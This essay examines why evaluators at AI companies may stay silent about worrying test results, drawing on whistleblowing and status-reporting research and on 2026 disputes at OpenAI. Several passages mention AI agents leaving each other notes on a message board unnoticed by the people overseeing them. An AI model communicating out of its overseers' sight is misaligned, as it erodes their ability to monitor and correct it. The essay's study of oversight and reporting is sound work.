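Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied how blame and deadlines affect whether people report problems. Park's thesis has an earlier, more detailed account of the experiment. They recruited 192 undergraduates and analyzed answers from 159, excluding those who misread the scenario or left questions blank. The students were about 23 on average and had between two and three years' work experience. Each imagined working on a software project called CAPS, in which one of two main modules had a serious defect. About half read that an outside vendor had built the faulty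 module, and the rest read that they were responsible for it. The software was due to reach an important customer in either one month or twelve.

Students were more willing to report the defect when the vendor was at fault. Park measured the links between the steps with path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on one measure tended to score half a standard deviation higher on the next, other things being equal. The coefficient was 0.61 between judging that someone ought to report the defect and feeling responsible for reporting it, and 0.49 between feeling responsible and being willing to report it.

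Being able to blame a vendor strengthened the judgment that someone ought to report the defect (0.35) and also raised willingness directly (0.16). The indirect effect through that judgment was 0.35 × 0.61 × 0.49, or about 0.10, so the total effect on willingness was about 0.26. A near deadline affected willingness only through the earlier steps, with a total effect of about 0.12 by the same calculation. The deadline might have mattered more if the two versions had felt more different. Students with a year to go already rated the urgency at about 5.1 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for those with a month.

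The effect of having a chance to shift the blame may also depend on where people come from. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, found that such a chance affected American participants' willingness to report but had no significant effect on Korean participants.

Evaluators usually didn't build the model, which should make reporting easier, but their bad news is about colleagues' work, whereas the students could blame an outside company. Sometimes evaluators must also report their own mistakes. If a new test reveals an ability that last month's test missed, the person who ran the earlier test has to admit that the all-clear was wrong, perhaps after the company has relied on it. Judging by the CAPS experiment, people are likely to be especially reluctant to report such a finding.

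The result about deadlines applies poorly to AI companies. In the scenario, reporting the defect promptly could help the project finish on time, because somebody could still fix it, whereas reporting a dangerous capability tends to put the release date at risk. Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to correct defects, but a manager who stressed the launch date to an evaluator might get less reporting.

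### How much the size of the harm matters

In 1991 the business ethics scholar Thomas Jones used the term "moral intensity" for the features of a situation that strengthen its moral demands. They include how much harm is at stake, how likely and how soon it is, and how close the decision-maker feels to the victims. Park tested the effect of the amount of harm in a second experiment, with a much more alarming scenario and 155 students.

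Some students imagined working on software that aimed radiation at cancer patients, and discovering a bug that could deliver a lethal dose. Others worked on software that invested people's savings, and discovered a bug that could bankrupt them. The bug would affect either 99% of patients or clients, or one in a billion. In every version the boss disliked hearing about bugs and the company had fired people for reporting them. If the participant kept quiet, nobody would ever know. The students rated how likely they were to report the bug, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and the averages were:

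| | Affects 99% of users | Affects one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal radiation dose | 6.26 | 5.14 |
| Bankruptcy | 5.89 | 4.71 |

Willingness rose by a little over a point when the bug affected almost everyone. Whether the victims died or went bankrupt made no significant difference to how serious the students thought the impact would be. Average willingness was about 0.4 points higher for the lethal bug than for the bankrupting one, but Park's model included no test of that difference.

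The average score changed by only about one point, although the share of people affected differed by a factor of nearly a billion. A bug that affects one patient in a billion would probably never kill anybody, yet students still leaned towards risking their jobs to report it. The higher average, 6.26, was close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger difference. But the high score for a nearly harmless bug suggests that many students were describing how a decent person behaves rather than predicting what they would do.

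The results also don't fit the steps in Park's model neatly. In the model, people who see great harm judge that someone ought to report the bug, then feel responsible, then become willing to report it. Multiplying the strengths of these three links (0.38 × 0.58 × 0.57) gives a modest effect of about 0.13. But the students' ratings of the harm and of their own willingness correlated at 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many students may have gone almost directly from seeing great harm to being willing to report the bug.

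An evaluator may be more likely to report a harm they can picture vividly. It is easy to picture a radiation machine killing its patients, but hard to picture the harm from a 15-point rise on a test of laboratory knowledge, even if the model eventually helps someone start an epidemic. The possible victims are also strangers and the harm may never happen, while a delayed launch would disappoint colleagues this week.

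Park also found that students who scored higher on a morality questionnaire were more inclined to report at every step, with coefficients of 0.35, 0.23 and 0.15, while being generally talkative had no significant effect. But the questionnaire included statements such as "I respect authority" and "I like harmony in my life", which could equally describe someone who never contradicts the boss. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz, who found that people more concerned with loyalty were less likely to blow the whistle. An evaluator who is both conscientious and devoted to the team could feel torn about reporting.

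### A replication with a different result

Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. They confirmed that people who thought someone ought to report the bad news felt more responsible for doing so, though only for reporting inside the organisation. They did not reproduce some other results. Participants who saw more risk in the project were not reliably more likely to think that someone ought to report its status, and seeing wrongdoing had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility.

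Most surprisingly, participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to report to someone in their chain of command, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had found. In the model, feeling responsible is the last step before a person reports a private worry.

Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and the laws that followed them may have made people more sensitive to these issues. That might explain why wrongdoing had a different effect in 2016, but doesn't obviously explain why a more responsible person would avoid the manager. Perhaps people who feel responsible try to solve the problem themselves before telling anyone. Park cites earlier research in which people who felt responsible for a problem put more effort into solving it, although feeling responsible for a problem is not quite the same as feeling responsible for reporting it. An evaluator might similarly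 spend a week improving a test before mentioning the result.

One reversal makes any exact figure for the link between responsibility and willingness doubtful, but it is not enough to reject the link, because the two rose together in both of Park's experiments.

None of these experiments shows that people go through the steps in order, either. The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios, so they can conclude that a vendor's fault or a wider harm changed people's answers, but they could not randomly assign a sense of responsibility. In Park's experiments, the same questionnaire measured responsibility and willingness to report, and a student who wanted to appear conscientious would have scored high on both. Park ran statistical checks for this distortion and concluded that it was unlikely to be serious, but such checks cannot show whether responsibility or willingness came first.

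The scenarios also leave out the first step, because they tell participants at the start that there is a serious problem.

### Weighing the good against the cost

The step model lists what has to happen before someone reports, but it doesn't explain why a person who feels responsible might still hold back. In *Toward a Theory of Whistleblowing Intentions* (2010), Mark Keil and others proposed that people form an overall impression of how the benefits of reporting compare with its drawbacks, and that other influences work by changing this impression. They tested the idea on 159 experienced IT project managers, who resemble staff at an AI company more closely than undergraduates do. The overall impression accounted for a significant part of most of the predicted effects.

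In a much simplified version of the theory, a person reports when p × B is greater than C, where p is the chance that the report changes the decision, B is how much the person values the good that change would do, and C is the personal downside of reporting.

Suppose the evaluator with the biology test has three days until launch. In arbitrary units, the evaluator values preventing the harm at 50, and values not annoying the team or risking a reputation for false alarms at 8. The evaluator thinks a report has a 10% chance of changing anything, so its expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5. That is less than 8, so the evaluator stays silent. Then a colleague mentions that the company delayed another model last month over a similar result. The evaluator raises the estimate to 20%, which raises the expected benefit to 10, and reports the finding. The break-even chance is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%.

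Other changes can tip the decision too, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | p | B | C | p × B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator expects managers to ignore the report | 0.1 | 50 | 8 | 5 | Silent |
| Managers acted on a similar report last month | 0.2 | 50 | 8 | 10 | Reports |
| Managers acted, but there is an even chance that the result is a bug | 0.2 | 25 | 8 | 5 | Silent |
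| Managers may ignore the report, but the team welcomes concerns | 0.1 | 50 | 4 | 5 | Reports |

Two evaluators can therefore stay silent for different reasons. One who expects punishment would speak up if the company offered convincing protection, but protection alone might do little to persuade one who expects to be ignored. An organisation's climate can affect both expectations.

Colleagues also affect the decision. If five people have seen the same result and one report would be enough, each may reasonably think that another report would add little. The value of p then falls for all five, and possibly nobody reports the result. This is one possible explanation of what happened in the seizure experiment.

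Some experimental evidence suggests that p matters. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which almost nobody reported misconduct when the culprits faced only mild and hesitant punishment, and misconduct was more common than with no reporting system at all. When punishment was severe and certain, a reporting system could deter misconduct. The participants were deciding whether to report cheating, not honest bad news, but an evaluator also has to guess whether a report will lead to anything.

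The rule leaves out what the evaluator could lose by staying silent. Suppose the evaluator sees a 10% chance that an investigation will later expose the silence, and expects to lose 40 if it does. The expected loss from silence is then 4, so the loss from reporting is only 4 greater, and an expected benefit of 5 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. Nobody could ever find out in Park's radiation scenario, but at an AI company, logs can show years later who ran a test and what the model did.

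Few people would do this sum consciously, and Keil et al. describe a holistic impression rather than a calculation. The radiation experiment also counts against taking the rule literally. With a one-in-a-billion bug, B was close to zero and C included the risk of dismissal, but students still leaned towards reporting. Perhaps they overstated their willingness to report. But some people do treat reporting as a duty and will report even when C exceeds B, and a company that thinks only about incentives may overlook how much it depends on these people.

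### When bad news is also an achievement

A person may gain from reporting some findings. An evaluator who reports an impressive technical result like Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may get credit, the safety team may get more staff, and the company can present itself as both ahead of its rivals and responsible. If these rewards are large enough, people would have little reason to keep quiet and would be more likely to exaggerate a finding than to leave it unreported.

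A dispute of this kind arose after Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Withholding a product because it is too powerful also advertises its power, so it was reasonable to ask whether Anthropic had overstated the danger. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

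The danger was therefore not just marketing. If Anthropic overstated anything, it did so by describing two abilities as one leap when the evidence for one was stronger than for the other. An honest and excited evaluator could easily do the same.

The rule from the previous example can include a personal gain, G, so that a person reports when p × B + G is greater than C. With p at 0.1, B at 50 and C at 8, a person who gains 4 would report, because 5 + 4 is greater than 8. But a person who gains 9 would report even when B is zero and the finding does no good to anyone. An evaluator with that much to gain has a reason to show managers the most dramatic demonstration and leave out the attempts that failed.

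This weakens the case for a mum effect at AI companies, but only for some findings. People can earn credit by showing that a model is strong, but much less by showing that an earlier test was too weak, that the safety filters don't work or that the model ignored its restrictions. The OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in May had no achievement to claim. The consequences of a finding also matter, because managers may welcome one that justifies an impressive limited release and resent one that stops the release entirely.

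Exaggeration and silence can also occur together. An evaluator could write a memo that dwells on a spectacular attack and barely mentions doubts about whether the safeguards would stop it. Repeated exaggeration could also make later silence more likely. Managers who have heard several warnings about problems that turned out to be minor may discount the next warning, which lowers p for whoever has to raise it.

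### What people say they would do

Most of this evidence is about intentions. People may overestimate their courage, especially on a questionnaire, where saying they would report has no consequences for them.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. The characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to what people said they would do than to whether they had reported. Vignette experiments, which ask people what they would do in a hypothetical case, are therefore likely to make these factors look more important than they are in practice.

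Very few researchers had checked whether people who say they would report actually do. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, note that the meta-analysis found only two studies of the link between intentions and actual reporting, and that this limited evidence suggested no relationship. They then looked at 40 later publications that cited the meta-analysis and found that none had examined the link either.

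The meta-analysis also found that the threat of retaliation made people less likely to say that they would report, but was unrelated to whether people had actually reported. Taken at face value, this would mean that C affects what people think they would do but has hardly any effect on what they do.

Bjørkelo and Bye argue that timing may explain part of the puzzle. In a vignette experiment, researchers describe or measure the threat of retaliation before people decide whether to report. In surveys of real cases, they ask about it afterwards, when the answers may reflect how the organisation treated people. In a 1984 survey by Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, employees who had taken their complaints outside the organisation expected the most retaliation, witnesses who had stayed silent expected less, and people who had reported only internally expected the least. The external whistleblowers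 may have expected retaliation beforehand and reported anyway, or they may have come to expect it because they had already suffered it. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured people's fears first and then waited to see who reported.

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared hypothetical and real reporting decisions in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious case of fraud or corruption at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The others said how likely they would be to report such a case. On a scale from 1 to 5, the hypothetical answers averaged 3.35 and the real ones 2.70. Real answers were scored 5 for yes and 1 for no, so an average of 2.70 means that a little over 40% had reported.

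Unlike the meta-analysis, Oelrich's survey suggests that fear matters more in real decisions than in imagined ones. The coefficient linking fear of retaliation to reporting was −0.32 for real cases and −0.08 for imagined ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because real cases could only be scored 1 or 5, which spreads the answers out more. After adjusting for this, the effect of fear is still a little over twice as large in real cases. In another analysis that kept only the most definite hypothetical answers, the difference was no longer significant. The survey also relied on memory, and people who stayed silent may remember being more afraid than they were because fear helps excuse their silence.

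Oelrich concludes that broadly the same factors influence real and imagined decisions, but that researchers should be cautious about the size of the effects. The software experiments should be read similarly. Blame and the scale of the harm probably affect whether an evaluator reports, but coefficients from business undergraduates are a poor guide to the size of those effects. The students' high willingness scores are an even poorer guide to how often evaluators speak up.

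Watching what people do is a more reliable method. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 1984 experiment in which Mary Brabeck gave 32 undergraduates articles containing deliberate errors, supposedly written by a professor, and recorded who reported the errors. In 1991 Miceli and colleagues staged apparent wrongdoing by a research assistant in front of students. Students who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to report in Brabeck's experiment but less likely to in Miceli's.

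An AI company could do something similar by planting a worrying result in a routine evaluation, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. It could then record whether the result was reported to a senior manager and how long that took. If the evaluator didn't report it, the company could use interviews to find out whether they had missed the result, thought it unimportant, left it to a colleague or been afraid to mention it.

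## How the climate of an organisation keeps people silent

An evaluator deciding whether to report a worrying result has to guess how managers will react. Most people have little experience of their own, so they rely on what happened, or what they heard happened, to colleagues who spoke up. An organisation has a climate of silence when most of its staff believe that speaking up about problems is useless or dangerous. The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described this climate in 2000, in a theory of how the belief forms and why it lasts.

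### How a climate of silence forms

Morrison and Milliken wanted to explain why whole organisations, not just a few timid employees, fall silent. They began with managers, many of whom fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates, because it can make them feel embarrassed or incompetent. These managers avoid such feedback where they can, and when they receive it, they tend to doubt its accuracy or the motives of the person who gave it.

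Managers may also hold beliefs that make it seem reasonable to ignore criticism. They may think employees are selfish and can't be trusted, that managers know best about anything important, or that agreement is healthy and dissent is a sign of trouble. Managers may never state these beliefs, or even realise they hold them.

Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and give employees no regular way to comment on them. They seldom ask for criticism, and they react badly when they get it. Employees notice this, discuss it among themselves and conclude that speaking up is pointless or unsafe. The managers then hear few objections and assume that everyone agrees with them, so they have no reason to change.

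Suppose an evaluator asks for two more weeks to test a model's knowledge of biology. The manager replies that the team has already discussed this, and leaves the evaluator out of the next launch meeting. The evaluator tells two colleagues. A month later, one of them sees an odd result and puts it in an appendix rather than raising it with the manager. That colleague has never had a bad experience with the manager, and the manager doesn't know that anyone is holding back.

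People who expect to be ignored may also stay silent, so a company can have a climate of silence without ever punishing anyone. If managers thank evaluators for their findings but launch on the planned date every time, staff will eventually stop reporting them.

Morrison and Milliken's theory gives mixed predictions for AI companies. It predicts more silence where top managers differ from employees in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and where people with a background in economics or finance dominate top management. Many leaders of AI companies are researchers instead, so evaluators may find them easier to approach. OpenAI also has a formal route upwards through its Safety Advisory Group. But a few executives make the final decision on a release, and they are under heavy pressure to keep up with competitors.

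### Psychological safety is a narrower idea

Amy Edmondson, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, studied psychological safety, a related belief, shared by a team's members, that they can admit errors and raise problems without being punished or humiliated. She became interested in the idea after studying medication errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but they reported more. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about their mistakes.

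Counts of dangerous capability findings could be misleading in the same way. If one AI company records forty worrying results in a year and another records five, the first company's models may be more dangerous, or its evaluators may be less afraid to record what they find.

Psychological safety is a property of a team, while Morrison and Milliken described a belief that spreads through an organisation. An evaluator may tell a team lead everything, but the lead may say nothing to the executives. Psychological safety also concerns whether speaking up is dangerous, not whether it is futile. An evaluator may feel safe raising a doubt at a team meeting but not bother, because everybody knows the launch date won't move.

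How often employees speak up seems to depend more on whether they think they can influence what happens at work, while how often they hold something back seems to depend more on psychological safety. Sherf and colleagues found this in a meta-analysis and a six-month study of a panel of employees, both described in *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar, 2023).

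Speaking up and staying silent are not exact opposites, because someone may make suggestions every day and still keep one frightening observation private. A manager who judges the climate by how lively the meetings are could miss that silence.

Most of this research comes from other industries. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar found few studies of silence in software teams and planned a survey to test whether the same pattern holds there. They also mention an experiment on a distributed software project where some of the usual explanations for silence seemed not to apply.

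### Experiments on climate and hidden information

In 2004 Mark Keil, H. Jeff Smith, Suzanne Pawlowski and Leigh Jin published a role-playing experiment on why people hesitate to report bad news about a software project. They extended the step model of whistleblowing with ideas from agency theory, an economic theory about people who act on someone else's behalf but have their own interests and know things the other person doesn't (information asymmetry). The extended model explained a significant part of the variation in people's reluctance to report.

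In 1993 Paul Harrison and Adrian Harrell found that people playing project managers in an experiment were more inclined to continue a failing project when they had a personal incentive to do so and knew things about the project that their superiors did not. Hidden information might matter because people gain little by keeping quiet if their boss will find out anyway.

At an AI company, information asymmetry varies from one kind of bad news to another. A manager can look up a test score but can't easily tell how much effort went into elicitation. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an evaluator expects to lose 8 by reporting a problem and 40 if a manager later discovers that the evaluator hid it:

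| What the evaluator could hide | Chance that a manager finds out | Expected loss from hiding it | Loss from reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score on a shared results page | 80% | 32 | 8 |
| Hurried elicitation that may have made the score too low | 5% | 2 | 8 |

Even a purely selfish evaluator would report the high score, but not that the elicitation was hurried. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company whose evaluators reliably report scores could still hear very little about how far to trust those scores.

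Chongwoo Park and Mark Keil were the first to test Morrison and Milliken's theory, in *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009). They combined it with the step model and ran another role-playing experiment to test three possible causes of a climate of silence: the organisation's structures and policies, its managers' behaviour, and how much top managers differed from employees. All three contributed to a climate of silence, and they affected willingness to report both directly and through that climate.

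This supports an important part of the theory by suggesting that individuals pick up cues about an organisation and become less willing to report as a result. But participants in the role-playing experiment had no real colleagues to talk to, so it could not show how a belief spreads through a workforce. It also could not show how such a belief lasts for years, or whether managers' fear of criticism produces the structures in the first place.

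### Saving face in different countries

Culture might change how much these influences matter. In 2003 Bernard Tan and colleagues examined climate and information asymmetry in an individualistic culture and a collectivistic one, where people generally give more weight to the group. Keil and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States and South Korea in 2007 that looked at face, a person's standing in the eyes of others.

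In a 1944 account, the anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin distinguished two kinds of face in Chinese culture. *Lian* is the respect people have for someone's moral character, and *mianzi* is the prestige that comes from success. An evaluator who raises a false alarm risks losing mianzi by looking incompetent, while one who hides a real danger risks losing lian if anybody finds out.

Keil and colleagues found that a chance to shift the blame had a significant effect only on the Americans. Without that chance, Americans and Koreans did not differ significantly in their willingness to report. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that Koreans are generally more reluctant to deliver bad news. It also does not prove that the chance to shift blame affects the two groups differently, since an effect on the Koreans may have existed but been harder to detect.

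AI companies hire from all over the world, so these results are of limited use for predicting how a particular team will behave. But they suggest that the same remedy may work better in some of a company's offices than in others. For example, a promise not to blame evaluators for late discoveries might encourage some people much more than others.

### What is known about the climate at AI companies

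A climate is a shared belief, so the best evidence of one would be a survey of many employees. Company documents can show what the rules are, but not whether staff trust them. Named testimony is useful because readers can consider who is speaking and what that person could have seen. Claims from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence because readers can't do this.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in Berlin, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about their concerns and how their companies manage risk. AIWI promises to publish a report without comparing or ranking the companies, so that nobody has a reason to make an employer look better or worse. This is sensible, but the survey therefore won't show whether one company has a worse climate than another. Respondents may also be unusually worried, and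 the most frightened staff may not answer.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety. Staff therefore had written permission to speak up months before a team saw an agent using a message board in May. The policy is evidence against the idea that OpenAI officially discouraged reporting, but it is less informative about what an employee would have expected from a particular manager.

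Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign. The Information, a technology news site, reports that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

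The agreements restricted what people could say after leaving OpenAI. They did not stop an evaluator from telling a manager about a test result, but they fit Morrison and Milliken's description of managers who see criticism as a threat, and employees may have inferred from them how welcome criticism was inside the company. The agreements are evidence about OpenAI in 2024, and only weak evidence of what its staff believed two years later.

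Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had been disagreeing with the company's leaders for some time, so at least one senior person did speak up. If leaders gave safety too little priority, as Leike complained, less senior employees might have thought that speaking up was futile.

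David Robinson's account, published in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, is more recent. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That role probably gave Robinson a good view of how safety information was assembled before a release, but not necessarily of what happened inside each testing team.

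Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". The main complaint was that the company moved too fast and relied on finding problems and fixing them afterwards, not that it punished people who spoke up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that staff were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. Robinson also recalled never meeting a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

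Morrison and Milliken's theory doesn't quite cover the case where managers welcome criticism but leave nobody time to think about it. An evaluator who sees something strange on launch day may not have time to work out what it means before having to test the next model. Reporting to a manager who has no time may seem as futile to the evaluator as reporting to one who won't listen.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI had shelved a new Astra launch that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that a bad result could stop a launch. It doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about the pace of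 ordinary work, because a company can stop for a clear failure and still rush past an ambiguous one.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

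The researchers' own accounts partly match that claim. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Forlini quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI verbally gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason, without details. Balesni described a similar explanation but denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang, who managed safety programmes, cited a different reason, access to an executive's email.

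In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within their jobs and the company's working norms. They write that Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. They say that when Wang opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

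OpenAI denies that it punished the three fired employees for speaking up. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

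The dismissals could affect the climate whichever account is right, because other employees will react to what they believe happened, and most of them know little more than the public. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual staff in detail, but when it is vague about why it dismissed someone, rumours spread. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now lead to dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is".

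A careful employee might conclude that telling a manager about a finding is still safe but discussing it with METR is risky. That would be reasonable, since the dispute mainly concerns outside contacts, but the distinction could be hard to apply. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An OpenAI evaluator working beside one of them would need to know what the two could discuss.

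Wang's case may also worry colleagues who believe her account, in which she promptly admitted a mistake and later lost her job over the same access. Psychological safety depends on people expecting that they can admit mistakes without being punished. If OpenAI's account is right and there were other serious violations, the company would benefit from making clear that she didn't lose her job for admitting the mistake.

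The letter also praises the earlier culture, in which the three say staff could disagree openly. This praise is more convincing because they had an obvious motive to criticise OpenAI, though they also wanted to show that the dismissals had changed the culture. Their claim that colleagues are now afraid is plausible, but it is testimony from named people about how others feel, and a survey of those colleagues would be much better evidence.

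Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because its staff have complained in public. The climate at other companies may be no better, since a company whose staff were all too frightened to talk would produce very few news stories. The Information also reports that one AI company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

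### Who feels free to criticise in an AI team

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied how free people in AI teams felt to criticise. They recruited 16 people from three company teams and one activist group, all of whom had already discussed AI ethics with their teammates. The company teams came from a large American technology company and a European streaming company.

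Each team spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players pair an AI product with a user or an unexpected event and discuss what might happen. One card might describe autonomous food delivery and another a blind user. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the participants individually and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions at work.

Power within the group and people's sense of what was "in scope" affected what they were willing to say. The game could broaden a conversation, since people have little to lose by criticising an imaginary product. But Widder and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to change real products directly, and more likely to help people discover which colleagues shared their worries.

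In dangerous capability evaluations, a written standard can make it easier to raise the problems it lists and harder to raise any others. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research in which some AI workers feared that pressing for fairness would get them "labeled a troublemaker". A checklist could help by making such a concern a normal part of the job, but a concern that isn't on the list may then look like one person's private interest.

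When a model scores high in one of the three areas that OpenAI's framework covers, reporting it is clearly part of the evaluator's job. But an engineer who notices agents leaving each other notes has no obvious category for this, and must first persuade people that it belongs in the discussion. This could have contributed to the silence about the message board in May, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

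The study was small, and its participants worked on manufacturing, ethics advice and media streaming, so it can't show how common these problems are at companies building the most advanced models. Many teams refused to take part because their work was sensitive, and the ones that agreed may have been more comfortable with criticism than most.

### Public debate about risk, and reporting one result

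Many people at AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their work. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The companies also employ people, some of them senior, specifically to look for dangers.

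Hundreds of employees signed a public statement about the possible dangers of AI, which they would not have done if they were afraid to mention the subject. This is evidence against a general climate of silence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also signed, which suggests that some leaders don't see all dissent as unhealthy.

But an employee who signs a statement alongside the chief scientist isn't contradicting the boss. Reporting a result that could delay a launch is a different matter:

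| | Signing a statement about AI risk | Reporting a result that could delay a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who else is saying it | More than a thousand people, including executives | Perhaps nobody |
| What it asks for | Government support for future measures | A change to a particular product now |
| Who bears the cost | Nobody in the near future | Colleagues working on the launch |
| What happens if it is wrong | Nobody may know for years | Another test may show it within days |

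An evaluator could easily feel free to argue about human extinction at lunch but not to tell a colleague that their safety filter doesn't work. Sherf and colleagues found that people can speak up often and still hold things back often, which makes this more plausible.

General openness probably still helps. An evaluator who knows that the chief scientist worries about AI risk has some reason to expect to be taken seriously. People who join a company to make AI safer may also feel a stronger duty to report than the students in software experiments did. OpenAI's decision to shelve a launch shows that at least some specific results reach decision-makers. However, a failure on a scheduled test is much easier to report than a strange event that nobody planned to measure.

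The sightings in May and June happened when, according to the three dismissed researchers, staff could disagree freely, yet the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. If the researchers were right, an open culture was not enough to ensure that an important observation reached those leaders. Staff also have to recognise what they have seen and know who needs to hear it.

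A survey that asks employees whether they feel free to discuss AI safety would miss much of the problem. A more useful survey would ask whether, in the past year, they had seen a result that might have delayed a release, and if so, whom they told and how long they waited. It would also ask those who told nobody what had stopped them.

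## How status reports soften a finding on its way up

An evaluator who does report a worrying result usually tells one person, often a team lead. The executive who decides on the release may never speak to that evaluator and relies on status reports, the regular summaries that staff write for people above them. Many companies reduce such a summary to a colour, with green for a project going to plan, red for one in serious trouble, and amber for anything in between. A finding can become much milder as it passes through several summaries, even though everyone along the way passed it on.

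### A wrong view, then a flattering report

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, divided status reporting into two stages. First, the project manager judges how the project stands, and may be wrong. Then the manager decides what to report, and may make the project look better than the manager believes it is. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, their companion article from the same year, calls the mistaken judgment "error", the favorable slant "bias", and their combined effect "distortion".

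Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose a project is really red. The manager recognises this 70% of the time, takes the project for amber 20% of the time and for green 10% of the time. Managers who believe a project is red report red 60% of the time, amber 30% and green 10%. Those who believe it is amber report amber 60% of the time and green 40%. Those who believe it is green always report green. Multiplying the chances gives:

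| What the manager believes | Reports red | Reports amber | Reports green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 42% | 21% | 7% | 70% |
| Amber | 0% | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| Green | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| All managers | 42% | 33% | 25% | 100% |

Of every 100 of these failing projects, 25 reach the executive as green. In 10 of those, the manager honestly believed the project was green, and in 7 the manager knew it was red. In the other 8, the manager mistook red for amber and then reported it as green. Each of those two steps is small, and the manager may not feel that either was serious.

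The share of green reports would fall to 10% either if managers always reported what they believed, or if they always judged the project correctly but shaded their reports as before. A company that worked only on honesty, or only on better measurement, would leave the other problem in place. In Snow and Keil's own calculations, distortion could make a project's reported status very different from its true status, and the amount of distortion depended heavily on how much managers slanted their reports. They concluded that a report's reliability depends on the organisation's culture as well as the manager's skill.

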